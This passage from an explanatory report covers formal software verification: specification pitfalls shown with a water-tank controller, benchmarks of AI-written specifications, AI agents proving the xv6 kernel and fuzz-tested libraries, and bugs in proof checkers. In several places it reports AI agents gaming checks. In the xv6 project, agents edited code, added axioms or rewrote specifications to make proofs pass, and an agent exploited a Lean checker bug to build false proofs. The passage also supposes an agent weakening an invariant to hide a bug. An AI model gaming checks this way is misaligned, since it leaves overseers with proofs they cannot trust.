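| Contract for the controller | Given a reading r, order the valve to close if r ≥ C, and to open otherwise |

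The requirement is about water, but the contract can cover only readings and orders, because the software handles nothing else. The assumptions connect those readings and orders to the water. The engineer therefore needs one proof that the code meets the contract and another that the contract and the assumptions together imply the requirement.

The second proof also gives the value of C. Take the last reading below C. The sensor may have read 15 mm too low, so the true level was below C + 15. By the next reading the water may be 2 mm higher, and it may rise another 60 mm while the valve closes. The level therefore stays below C + 77, and the cut-off must be at least 77 mm below the rim, at 1,923 mm or lower. In general,

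C ≤ H − (vT + e + vp),

where H is the height of the rim, v the fastest rise, T the longest closing time, e the largest sensor error and p the time between readings. An engineer who allowed only for the closing time would set the cut-off at 1,940 mm, and the tank could then overfill by 17 mm.

An assumption may cover more equipment than it mentions. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, everything a safety function needs counts as safety-related, including utilities. If the valve needs compressed air to close, the 30-second assumption also covers the air supply.

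The tank is easy to specify because a water level is a number. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a camera has recognised a pedestrian.

### How a correct proof can permit an overflow

Suppose the engineer means to write that each reading is within 15 mm of the level L, but swaps the signs:

L + 15 ≤ r ≤ L − 15.

If no number can satisfy a specification's assumptions, the prover will accept a theorem that a tank never overflows even if the controller never closes the valve, because anything follows from a contradiction. A statement that is true only because its conditions never hold is called vacuous. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) describes a case from January 2022, when the company Notional Finance found that attackers could spend the same money twice through one of its verified programs. Part of the specification was vacuous, so a faulty program could pass the proof.

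A specification can also leave an output unconstrained. Suppose the function returns an order and the number of the valve that should receive it, but the contract mentions only the order. Code that sends "close" to the drain valve meets this contract, even though it makes the tank fill faster. Goldweber and colleagues found the same kind of gap in a verified encryption library from Amazon Web Services. Its code appeared correct, but the proof would also have passed for an encryption function that returned a single zero byte for every message.

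The remaining two mistakes are about the plant. If the link to the sensor fails and the controller keeps using an old reading of 1,800 mm, it will order the valve to stay open, which is correct for that reading, while the tank overflows. The engineer can add a rule that the valve must close after 3 seconds without a new reading. The water may then rise 6 mm between the last good reading and the order to close, instead of 2 mm, so the margin grows to 81 mm and the cut-off drops to 1,919 mm. This rule would not help if the sensor were stuck but still transmitting.

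The closing time may also be wrong, or become wrong. A corroded valve that takes 40 seconds would let the water reach 2,020 mm. If somebody fits a larger pump that raises the level by 3 mm a second, the margin has to be 90 + 15 + 3 = 108 mm, and the old cut-off allows an overflow of 31 mm. Changes after commissioning caused 20 percent of the 34 control-system incidents that IEC cited, second only to faulty specifications, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*.

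A tool can find the swapped signs and the missing valve number by analysing the formulas, but not the slow valve, because the formulas are consistent even though they do not match how the valve behaves.

### Checking a specification

Experts make these mistakes too. Goldweber and colleagues examined six published systems that already had proofs and found ten errors in their specifications. The tank's specification is short enough to check by reading, as developers usually say in defence of their own, but reading had not been enough for one of the six systems, which had a 48-line definition of what an attacker could do.

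The easiest check is for completeness and consistency. To check completeness, the engineer lists every kind of input and makes sure the contract gives exactly one response to each, as the Darlington engineers did with their tables. For the tank, the list should include a missing reading and an impossible one, such as 5,000 mm. To check consistency, a solver searches for at least one situation that satisfies all the assumptions. It would find none for the swapped signs. Goldweber and colleagues' tool also searches for outputs that the contract does not constrain, which led to the discovery of five of the ten errors. In one system, no postcondition depended on the input. The other four took less than an hour each to confirm after the tool's warning.

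Engineers can also test the specification on examples before any code exists. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) recommends checking that it accepts correct outputs (soundness) and rejects wrong ones (completeness). A tool can produce the wrong outputs by altering correct ones. For a reading of 1,930 mm, the tank's specification should accept "close the inlet valve" and reject both "open the inlet valve" and "close the drain valve". If the specification omits the valve number, it will wrongly accept "close the drain valve".

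Lahiri's example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no duplicates. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", but an empty result always satisfies it. The researchers found the problem with automated tests.

Small proofs about particular cases can check more of a specification than examples can. Goldweber and colleagues used them on QBFT, a protocol that lets the computers in a blockchain network agree on the next block even if some of them are malicious. They found three errors: one gave the modelled attacker too little freedom, and the other two allowed messages that should have been impossible. The errors had largely cancelled each other out, so the original safety proof passed, but it failed when the researchers corrected only the first error.

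Another check is to plant a fault in the program and see whether the proof fails. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be too weak. *MutDafny* (2025) describes a tool that automates this check for code written in the Dafny language.

| Planted change | Does the proof still pass? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The code closes the valve at 1,933 mm | No | The contract fixes the cut-off |
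| The code sends the order to the drain valve | Yes, if the contract omits the valve number | The contract is too weak |
| The assumed closing time becomes 40 seconds | No | The overflow theorem depends on the closing time |
| The code never closes the valve | Yes, if the assumptions contain the swapped signs | The assumptions contradict each other |
| The code writes a different message to its log | Yes | Probably harmless |

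As the last row shows, a person has to judge each fault that the specification misses, and there can be many. Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking*, planted random faults in two models and found that the existing specifications caught only 40 percent of them in one model and 60 percent in the other. Goldweber and colleagues change the specification instead. If the proof still passes with a stricter specification, the original allowed behavior that the code never produces, and the engineer can ask whether the specification should allow it.

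Finally, the engineer can derive consequences that someone who knows the plant can judge. The tank's contract and assumptions imply that the controller never orders the valve to close while the true level is below 1,908 mm, because a reading can be at most 15 mm too high. They also imply that with half the inflow, the water stops below 1,969 mm. An operator could check that figure with a slow test fill. If the water went higher, at least one of the assumptions would be wrong, and the checks on the formulas alone could not reveal that.

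### How well AI writes specifications

Most benchmarks of AI-written specifications use small programs. OpenAI's o3 wrote sound and complete specifications for 52.3 percent of the 189 Lean tasks in *VERINA*, the best result among the models first tested.

*CLEVER* has 161 programming problems described in plain language. For each problem, the AI system must write a specification in Lean without seeing a reference specification written by a person, then prove that the two are equivalent. It must also write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed all of these steps for more than one problem.

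*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three coding agents on the same problems. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, wrote an arguably valid specification for 159 of the 161 (98.8 percent), but proved only 67 of them equivalent to the reference.

Most of this gap came from the references. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 references, and the benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. One more problem had faulty supporting code. Of the remaining 80 problems, Claude Code matched the reference in 65, or 81.3 percent. In 13 of the other 15, its specification and the reference were different but defensible readings of the description, most often because they treated unusual inputs differently.

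Both percentages combine the results of up to three runs. In a single run, Claude Code matched at most 72.5 percent of the sound references. The 98.8 percent figure is less certain because the agent itself judged which specifications were valid, though the researchers inspected its arguments and found them reliable.

The errors in the references were often small slips in logic. In 15 problems, people had written "and" where they meant "if … then", or the reverse. For the tank, this would turn "if the reading is at least 1,923, the order is 'close'" into "the reading is at least 1,923 and the order is 'close'". No controller can satisfy the second version when the tank is half full. Another 12 problems had missing brackets. Claude Code rarely made such slips. Its errors were mostly missing constraints, and a short set of instructions cut the number of faulty specifications from 10 to 2 per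 run.

Trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the flawed reference specifications. For 34 of them, Claude Code wrote a program and proved that it met the flawed specification. Comparing two specifications written separately exposed many more errors. This suggests having two people, or a person and an AI, formalise the same requirement independently, then using a prover to look for a case where the two versions differ. This check would probably catch a missing valve number, but not a wrong closing time that both had copied from the same data sheet.

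*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on a more open task. The agent receives a Python program with a short description and some tests, and must decide which theorems to state. Claude Code, here running the smaller model Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex always produced files that Lean accepted as well formed. But when another language model compared their theorems with those of human experts, both scored about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest score among the five systems was 0.156. Miranda and colleagues conclude that stating the right theorem is at least as much of a bottleneck as proving it.

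That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence. CLEVER showed that comparing a specification with a single reference can be misleading, and here a language model judged the match without a proof. A low score may mean only that the agent chose different theorems from the experts. The agents also failed to prove most of the theorems they chose themselves.

VeriBench is closer to the situation of a company with old code and few written requirements. The main danger there is copying the code's mistakes into the specification. If a programmer had typed 1,932 instead of 1,923, an agent working only from the code could prove that the valve closes at 1,932 mm, and the tank could still overflow by 9 mm.

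### A proved design and a faulty program

An account by Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, shows how these problems arise in a working system. Monad accepts transactions before it has finished executing earlier ones, so it uses a balance that is several blocks out of date to decide whether a sender can pay the fee. If the sender has too little money, the whole chain can halt. The design therefore reserves up to 10 units of currency in most accounts for fees, to allow for whatever may have changed since that balance was recorded.

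The engineers formalised the requirement that every accepted transaction can pay its fee, and in July 2025 they proved that a model of the design meets it. The work took four person-weeks and revealed an error before anyone had written the code. The design checked only the sender's balance after each transaction, although a transaction could also drain another account. The proof assumed seven properties of the rest of the system.

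Programmers then implemented the check in C++. Meanwhile, another team had changed how balances were read, so that code relying on an exact balance had to record that it did. The new check didn't record this, so when transactions ran in parallel, it could use an outdated balance, much like the tank controller with its old reading. A computer on the test network crashed because a transaction could not pay its fee. The theorem about the model was still true, but nobody had yet proved that the code matched the model. Category Labs has since proved this match for the function, and it fixed the bug long before the public launch.

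In June 2026, the engineers gave Claude Opus 4.8 the faulty code and the design document, but it failed to find the bug in repeated trials. They then gave it the formal specification of the function. It first produced a bogus proof sketch, but found the bug when they explicitly asked for a counterexample. The engineers now write the specification, ask for counterexamples, correct the design and ask again before attempting a proof. They have seen agents spend days trying to prove something false. These are a few trials on one company's software, but they suggest that a specification can be worth writing even if nobody goes on to prove that the code meets it.

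The theorem's fee requirement also allowed unnecessary cancellations, which users cared about. An internal review found that the system was cancelling some transactions this way. Similarly, a valve that closed too early would not violate the tank's safety requirement. Category Labs writes that a second theorem, limiting cancellations to cases where a later fee was really at risk, would have prevented the problem.

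### Specification as the main difficulty

Kleppmann expects that as AI automates proof, the challenge will move to defining the specification correctly. He still counts this as progress, because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. He also thinks the risk of AI losing something in translation between ordinary and formal language is manageable. Category Labs likewise finds that judging whether a theorem states the right thing is increasingly the human bottleneck. In a keynote at the programming-languages conference PLDI, Kim (2026) called validation the new bottleneck and pointed out that AI now writes specifications too.

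The CLEVER results support Kleppmann's view on writing specifications. Claude Code produced plausible formulas for nearly every problem and found errors in about half of the human-written ones. The main difficulty is therefore checking the specification, which no proof checker can do. Lahiri argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct, because it has to match what the user wants.

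Control systems have long had this bottleneck, though. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept its analysis of those 34 incidents unchanged from the 1995 edition, so the finding that faulty specifications were their leading cause is more than 30 years old. If proof became easier, the problem would become more visible. It might also shrink, since formalising a requirement forces engineers to ask what should happen when a reading is missing.

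People may be able to do much of the checking without reading formulas. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a tool that looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs disagree and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the same kind of question would suit the tank. An engineer could decide from a desk whether the valve should close after 3 seconds without a reading, or what the controller should do with a reading of 5,000 mm. But somebody has to time the valve to find out whether it closes in 30 seconds, and time it again as it ages.

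## Producing and maintaining the proof, by hand and with AI agents

Once engineers are reasonably confident in a specification, somebody has to prove that the code meets it. This used to take years of expert work. In several projects from 2026, AI agents wrote nearly all of the proof, but people usually still had to decide how to organise it.

### What proving involves

Suppose the tank controller keeps unread sensor readings in a buffer with 8 slots. The variable `used` counts the readings in the buffer, and `free` counts the empty slots. At the start, `used` is 0 and `free` is 8.

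```
add:     if free > 0 then used := used + 1, free := free - 1
remove:  if used > 0 then used := used - 1, free := free + 1
```

The engineer wants to prove that used never exceeds 8, because a ninth reading would overwrite other memory. A direct proof would show that this property holds at the start and that each operation preserves it. The remove operation preserves it because it only lowers used, but add does not always preserve it. If used were 8 and free were 1, add would raise used to 9. The program can never reach that state, but "used ≤ 8" alone does not rule it out.

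The proof therefore needs the stronger invariant that used + free = 8 and neither number is negative. If free is at least 1, then used is at most 7, so add can raise it to at most 8. Both operations leave the sum unchanged. The stronger statement is easier to prove because the engineer may assume more about the state before each step. Finding such invariants is usually the hardest part, and for a real program they can fill many pages.

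The engineer then splits the argument into lemmas, which are small theorems that other proofs can reuse. This example needs one for the starting state and one for each operation. An engineer proving something about code that calls `add` a thousand times can then cite the lemma for `add` without re-examining its code. Many small proof obligations remain, such as deriving used + 1 ≤ 8 from used + free = 8 and free ≥ 1. Solvers can prove many of these automatically, as Atelier B did with 83 percent of the obligations for the metro controller.

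*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports the labour and length of some famous proofs written by hand. The CompCert compiler took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines. The line count includes the compiler and the definitions of the languages it translates, so it exceeds Donaldson's count of 32,000 lines of proof. The seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Other estimates of the labour are higher, such as the 27 person-years used earlier to judge ARIA's targets, probably because they count different parts of the project. These figures imply that an expert produced roughly 10,000 to 14,000 lines a year, or about 45 to 65 per working day.

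### The agent loop

An AI agent can find the buffer's invariant by trial and error.

| Step | For the buffer |
|---|---|
| Propose | The agent writes a proof that each operation preserves used ≤ 8 |
| Check | The proof assistant rejects the part about add |
| Read the error | The message shows the unproved goal, used + 1 ≤ 8, and the available facts, used ≤ 8 and free > 0 |
| Repair | The agent sees that nothing connects free to used, adds used + free = 8 to the invariant and tries again |

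Researchers used this loop before agents became common. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024) describes Baldur, a system from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google. Its language model wrote a whole proof, and when the proof assistant Isabelle found an error, the system returned the proof and the error to the model. Together with another tool, Baldur proved nearly 66 percent of the theorems in its test set.

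Today's agents can also search a project's files, add their own lemmas and work for hours, but they have needed direction on larger tasks. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a formal-methods expert found that Claude Code could complete many complex steps alone but needed a human "project manager" for the whole formalisation.

Language models make mistakes and sometimes cheat, but the proof assistant checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agent. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in about 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody had read the proof, but the organisation that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

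Someone still has to check that the agent proved the right statement and assumed nothing extra. An agent that could not prove the buffer lemma might change the goal to used ≤ 9, or add an axiom that free is always 0 when used is 8, and the proof assistant would accept either change. Anthropic guarded against both when its agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. Its researchers checked the proof in Lean and confirmed that it used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate tool compared the theorem's statement with the one in Lean's main mathematical library. The agents finished in just under two weeks, while a team working by hand spent six years formalising the Feit–Thompson theorem, another large result.

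### A proof of the xv6 kernel

The most detailed account of agents proving a large piece of software comes from two MIT computer scientists. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) proved the kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. At 6,657 lines of C and assembly, the kernel is smaller than seL4 but in some ways harder to verify, because it runs on several cores at once, accepts interrupts while its own code is running, and includes a file system. Kaashoek and xv6's other developers had not designed it with proof in mind.

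The theorem covers the 8,725 machine instructions that the compiler produced, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. The modeled computer has a disk and eight cores based on RISC-V, an open processor design, and it can lose power at any moment.

One main result is that if a user types "echo hello world", the computer can print only "hello world" or one of several listed errors. A fault almost anywhere in the kernel could cause some other output, so the proof has to cover memory protection, interrupts, the disk driver and the code that starts programs. It also shows that a program that has not been proved correct cannot corrupt the kernel's memory, and that the file system stays consistent after a power failure.

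#### What the people had to design

Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the framework for the proof. It uses concurrent separation logic, in which each part of a proof owns the memory its code may change and can ignore everything else. Data that several cores share belongs to a lock. If the buffer's counters belonged to a lock, for example, the proof for any code holding the lock could assume used + free = 8, as long as the code made this true again before releasing the lock.

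The agents, which ran in Claude Code, were good at proving a function correct once it had a clear specification, but bad at choosing abstractions. In the file system, they specified every function by its effect on the bytes on the disk, and the specifications became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them reason about files and directories instead, and the agents then completed the proofs. People also had to work out which function owned which shared data.

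On several large tasks, the agent kept adding lemmas and cases for days without getting closer to the goal. Kaashoek and Zeldovich concluded that they had not fully understood these problems themselves. Each time, they threw the work away and gave a new agent a more precise goal, and three tasks needed three attempts each.

Review by other agents sometimes helped. One agent had spent about two days revising a faulty design for the part of the kernel that caches disk data. Two other agents then reviewed the design, and it went through about ten rounds of feedback and revision in a few hours. After that, the first agent finished the proof in about two hours.

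Some agents also took shortcuts. While trying to prove a function that had an undetected bug, one agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom. Others rewrote a function's specification to make the proof easier. Kaashoek and Zeldovich responded by putting specifications and proofs in separate files, to make clear which files the agents should not change. A bad specification for one function would usually be found anyway, because the final proof combines that function with the rest of the kernel and would fail.

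A mistake in the final theorem is more dangerous. At one point, the theorem about power failures assumed that the computer always restarted with a new disk, so the theorem was worthless as evidence that files survive. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that neither researcher had read in full. They learned of it only when they asked an agent to confirm that every part of the project was complete.

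#### The bugs and the gaps

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, of which 10 were in the kernel and one was in the search program grep. It also uncovered a bug in the official RISC-V model and another in the tool that translates that model into Lean. Some of the bugs in xv6 would be very hard to find by testing:

- After loading a new program, the kernel did not clear old instructions from the processor's instruction cache, so a core could run part of a program that had previously occupied the same memory.
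- If two processes deleted and created files at just the wrong moment, the disk could lose track of some space until the next restart.
- The startup code worked on the emulator that developers used, but not on hardware that follows the RISC-V specification exactly.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich were initially unsure about their fix for the second of these bugs, because it handled files in a way that no other part of the kernel did. They added it to the public version of xv6 once the proof succeeded.

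The theorem includes no liveness property, so a kernel that never printed anything would satisfy it. Running xv6 shows that it does print, but no proof guarantees that every program will keep making progress. The theorem also does not show that one program cannot learn another's secrets. seL4's confidentiality proof does show this, except for leaks through timing. The xv6 kernel can also still stop by design when it runs out of certain resources, such as space in its table of open files.

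### Lines of proof and the cost of labour

The xv6 proof is far longer than its hand-written predecessors, even in proportion to the code.

| Proof | Lines of proof | Lines of source code | Proof lines per source line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 32,000 | 6,000 | About 5 |
| seL4 | 200,000 | 9,300 | About 22 |
| xv6, everything | 1,597,440 | 6,657 | About 240 |
| xv6, without lines that tools generated | 1,266,274 | 6,657 | About 190 |
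| xv6, only lines about the kernel | 724,667 | 6,657 | About 109 |

The difference is partly due to scope. The xv6 proof deals with individual machine instructions and several cores, and the full count includes proofs of the shell and other programs whose source is not among the 6,657 lines. Style also contributes. Human experts write general-purpose tactics that find many small steps automatically, to avoid typing each one. The agents wrote the steps out, which makes the proof longer but faster to check. After finishing in Rocq, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had an agent move the whole development to Lean. The new version was about half as long, so the ratio for the same kernel code fell from about 240 to about 120.

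Length was a rough guide to the labour of writing a proof by hand, but it no longer is when agents write the proof. The xv6 project took 102 days, including the time to build the framework, so its two researchers spent at most 204 person-days on it, slightly less than one person's working year. Per line of source code, this is about 15 times faster than seL4 if seL4 took 20 person-years, and about 20 times faster if it took 27. The 30-fold speed-up that an ARIA team would need for a 5,000-line component now looks ambitious but not absurd.

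A typical company is unlikely to match this speed yet. Kaashoek had helped write the kernel, and both researchers had spent years on verified file systems. They typed 6,058 prompts totaling about 160,000 words, roughly three times the length of their paper. Most prompts were short requests to finish a particular proof, but the long ones contained design decisions that a less experienced team might have got wrong.

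They spent less than $3,000 on Claude subscriptions, plus the rent of several large virtual machines. Because subscriptions have a flat price and Claude ran for 2,153 hours, the price may not reflect what the computing cost to provide. Long proofs also take time to check. A complete check of the xv6 development takes about 81 minutes on 24 processor cores.

### Weaker properties across more code

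Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a much broader project with the verification company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Zeldovich co-authored the study. As in the xv6 work, the proofs are about RISC-V machine code, and Rocq checks them.

The researchers avoided much of the difficulty of writing specifications by starting from existing tests. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Each test has an entry point, a function that passes the input to the library. A normal test run shows that the program did not crash on the inputs the service tried. Claude wrote theorems stating that the program does not crash on any input up to a size limit, and proved them for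 239 entry points.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each theorem states that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, for the specified inputs under 64 MB.

Trying to prove these theorems exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine describes one in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination that a testing service is very unlikely to try. In another, a counter could drop below zero during decompression and let the program write outside its memory. Claude fixed the bugs it found and proved the fixed versions correct.

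The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 750,000 lines per entry point. The title's claim that Claude verified the libraries is too generous. The theorems cover the code each entry point can reach, but an application may call other functions. They also do not show that a decoder produces the right picture. They apply only to single-threaded RISC-V programs that include all their libraries in one file and run on a model of Linux. Most servers and phones use other processors, so they run different machine code from that in the proofs.

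The result still matters for infrastructure, because a proof that a parser or decompressor never corrupts memory rules out a large class of attacks. It also suggests that a company with old code and few written requirements could start with its existing tests.

For simpler guarantees, conventional automation can cover even more functions without a language model. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* (2026) describes a verification project on Rust's standard library, which has about 34,000 functions and a new release every six weeks. Rust prevents most memory errors, except in code that programmers mark "unsafe", and the library contains a lot of it.

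From November 2024, the Rust Foundation and Amazon Web Services paid outsiders for completed proofs. Contributors wrote more than 50 proofs with the tool VeriFast and 725 harnesses for the model checker Kani. A harness is a short program that calls a function with symbolic inputs, so the checker can examine all inputs together. But the number of new hand-written contracts levelled off around October 2025, when they covered only a small part of the Rust standard library.

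Amazon's engineers then built a tool that generates harnesses automatically. It produced 16,748, and Kani verified 11,970 of them, or about 71 percent. These results rule out errors such as reading past the end of an array, but most do little to show that the function does what it should. Only 989 functions, about 3 percent of the library, met a full contract, and that count includes some from the manual work.

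The tool also skipped more than 9,600 generic functions, which Rust compiles separately for each type of data they work on. Nobody had yet solved the contest's challenges on data shared between threads. The project found no new memory vulnerabilities, which the Rust Foundation sees as a good sign for the library's existing tests. It did find incorrect documentation and one operation that returned a wrong result.

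After receiving the requirements, an AI agent wrote a small interpreter for the 47 basic RISC-V instructions and proved part of it correct without human help. The agent separated the calculations from the code that handles input and output, wrote specifications and proofs for the calculations in Rocq, and converted the proved parts into an ordinary programming language. Instruction sets suit this approach because a manual already defines what each instruction does. But the agent also wrote the specifications, so somebody still has to compare them with the manual.

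### When the code or the prover changes

A finished proof applies to one version of the code. Suppose a programmer later adds an operation to the buffer that discards all unread readings:

```
clear:   used := 0
```

The programmer has forgotten to set `free` back to 8. If the buffer was full, both counters are now 0, `add` rejects every new reading, and the controller keeps running without data. The proof now fails, as it should, because `clear` does not preserve `used + free = 8`.

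An agent asked only to repair the proof could hide this bug. It could weaken the invariant to used + free ≤ 8, with neither number negative, and all three operations would preserve that. The weaker invariant would still imply that used never exceeds 8, so the proof assistant would accept the new proof. A reviewer should therefore look at every change to an invariant and ask why the old one failed, even if the final theorem is unchanged.

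Proofs can also fail when the code has not changed. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, explains that automatic provers rely on heuristics, so some steps may become easier and others harder with a new version. Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. Seven years earlier, he had proved some code that moves data securely between areas of memory, but the latest prover could no longer complete the proof. He knew he could fix it by running the prover, giving it more time on the failed steps and adding hints where necessary. That would take several days, which he could not justify for code he already knew was correct.

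In 2026 he gave the job to an AI agent, along with the code, the tools and his original article about the proof. They briefly discussed the general strategy before the agent started work. Ochem thinks this approach works especially well for SPARK because the code already contains specifications and much of the reasoning behind the proof. His company benefits if customers find proof easier, and this was a single small program. Still, the task suits an agent well because the specification stays fixed, the prover identifies each failed step, and an expert has already worked out why the code is correct.

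The xv6 project offers better evidence about maintenance because Kaashoek and Zeldovich measured it. Their proof refers to exact machine instructions and addresses, so even a tiny change to the source can break proofs throughout the kernel. Few people would be willing to repair them by hand after every compilation. The researchers moved the proof to a new version of the code 26 times and have timings for 25 of these updates. The median update took an agent 35 minutes and needed two prompts. The longest took 12.2 hours, partly because an extra check in the new code required a different specification. In total, the 25 updates used less than 2 percent of the agents' time.

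Adapting to a new address was much faster than changing a specification or an invariant, which many other proofs depended on. The agents were also worse at reorganising existing proofs than at writing new ones, and tended to drift back to the old design. A company that keeps refining what its product should do will therefore have maintenance costs above these averages. It will also depend on agents for as long as it maintains the proof, since no ordinary engineering team could maintain 1.6 million lines by hand.

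### Did the help come too late?

Dickson's forecast that AI would help too late was mainly about models and specifications, not about finding proofs. The xv6 and OSS-Fuzz results show that agents can now do most of the proving for many kinds of software.

Evidence on specifications is more mixed. The agents in the CLEVER test wrote plausible specifications for small, clearly described problems, but inferring the intended behaviour of existing software is harder. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested this on 21 known bugs that made programs break their own rules without necessarily crashing. In one method, the model Claude Mythos 5 tried to write an informal proof that the code was correct and looked for places where the argument failed.

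Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that this method found 8 of the 21 bugs when the model had to work out the rules from the source code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule that each bug violated. Supplying the rules also raised the number found by reviewing the code without attempting a proof, from 11 to 20. Recent Claude models had memorized most of the older bugs in training, so the scores may be too high, but the gap between the two conditions is large. For this model, working out what the code should do was a bigger obstacle than reasoning about whether the code did it.

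A proof can also rest on an inaccurate model of the hardware. The xv6 proof used an official model of the RISC-V processor, to which Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of the memory, disk and other devices. They compared the combined model with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor. Their 77 tests revealed 35 differences, many of them harmless. In one serious case, their model's disk completed requests in the order it received them, whereas the emulator's disk could reorder them. They corrected the model and had to revise the driver's proof.

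Engineers can find such errors in a model of a computer by running the same instructions on the real machine and comparing the results. A water company can test a model of a pump or valve in a similar way, though more slowly and with less certainty. Nobody can run comparable tests on a model of how a new virus affects people over several years, which was Dickson's own example, so his forecast still looks reasonable for proofs about biology or human behaviour. For login servers, file decoders and operating-system kernels, engineers already have usable models or can build and test them, and the help with proving has come early enough to use.

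## What must still be trusted after the proof

Testing the processor and disk models was necessary because every proof about software depends on things outside the program. Even if engineers have proved that the tank controller's source code meets its contract, the water stays below the rim only if every layer beneath the code also works correctly.

| Layer | What could be wrong | How engineers can depend on it less |
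|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | It accepts a false proof | Run a second checker that other people wrote |
| Compiler | It turns correct source code into wrong machine instructions | Use a proved compiler, or prove the machine code |
| Runtime library | It reserves too little memory for the program's data | Test it with generated inputs, prove it, or avoid it |
| Operating system | It lets another program overwrite the cut-off, or stops halfway through writing a file | Use a proved kernel, and test the code that connects the program to it |
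| Processor | An instruction does something different from what the manual describes | Prove the circuits, and compare the model with real chips |
| Sensor and valve | The readings drift or the valve sticks | Test them regularly, and add an independent device |

### The proof checker

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, is false. Lean and an independent checker, nanoda, both accepted the proof, but it was wrong. According to Lean's release notes (2026), it exploited two unrelated bugs, one in nanoda and one in Lean's kernel, which failed to check part of certain data-type definitions. Such a bug makes it possible to prove a contradiction and therefore any theorem, including one that a tank never overflows. The Lean team pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report,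 according to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Soundness bugs, which could let a proof assistant accept a false theorem, used to be rare in Lean. *Lean4Lean* reports that nobody found one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, throughout its release history. But four Lean releases between 22 July and 21 August 2026 fixed at least eight, and AI models had helped to find several of them. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more because AIs are "really good at exploiting soundness bugs" (quoted in Openwall, 2026). Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants too.

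An honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger one of these bugs, because most of them require a strange and carefully built definition. The danger comes from a dishonest supplier, or from an AI agent that tries anything to get its proof accepted, like the xv6 agent that added an axiom.

A second checker helps because both programs would have to accept a false proof. Lean describes a bug in which the kernel's result when checking whether two expressions were equal could depend on which others it had compared earlier. An OpenAI agent used this bug to construct two proofs of a contradiction, and nanoda, a second checker, rejected both. However, nanoda accepted another false proof that August because it shared a mistake with Lean's kernel about which expressions count as propositions. A second checker therefore gives the most protection when its programmers worked from the mathematical rules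 and not from the first checker's code. Running a second checker takes little time. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* page shows a checker written from scratch rechecking Lean's main mathematical library in about 37 minutes.

Engineers can also enlarge the trusted base without noticing. Lean has a shortcut that runs compiled code instead of having the kernel work through a calculation. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a text function whose compiled code did not match its mathematical definition. For a request for one byte at an enormous position, the definition gave an empty text and the compiled code gave the whole text. Trail of Bits combined the two results into a contradiction and "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The kernel worked correctly, but the shortcut adds an axiom that the compiled code is right.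 Users can find that axiom by having Lean list the axioms the theorem depends on.

### The compiler

Suppose the controller's source code closes the valve when the reading r is at least 1,919 mm, the cut-off that allows for a lost sensor link. If a faulty compiler produces an instruction that tests r > 1,919 instead of r ≥ 1,919, the valve stays open at a reading of exactly 1,919. In the worst case, the water then reaches the rim at 2,000 mm. The proof about the source code is still correct, but it does not cover the compiled instructions that the machine runs.

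CompCert, the proved C compiler, removes most of this risk. Let B(P) be the set of behaviours of a program P, meaning everything that someone outside the program could observe it do. CompCert's theorem is that if the source program S has no undefined behaviour, and CompCert compiles it to C, then

B(C) ⊆ B(S).

Every behaviour of the compiled program is therefore one that the source allows, so a safety property that engineers have proved for all behaviours of the source also holds for the compiled program. The source may allow more behaviours than the compiled program has, because the C language leaves some choices to the compiler. For example, if one function prints "a" and another prints "b", a C program that adds their results may call them in either order, so the source allows both "ab" and "ba". The compiled program might print only one of these.

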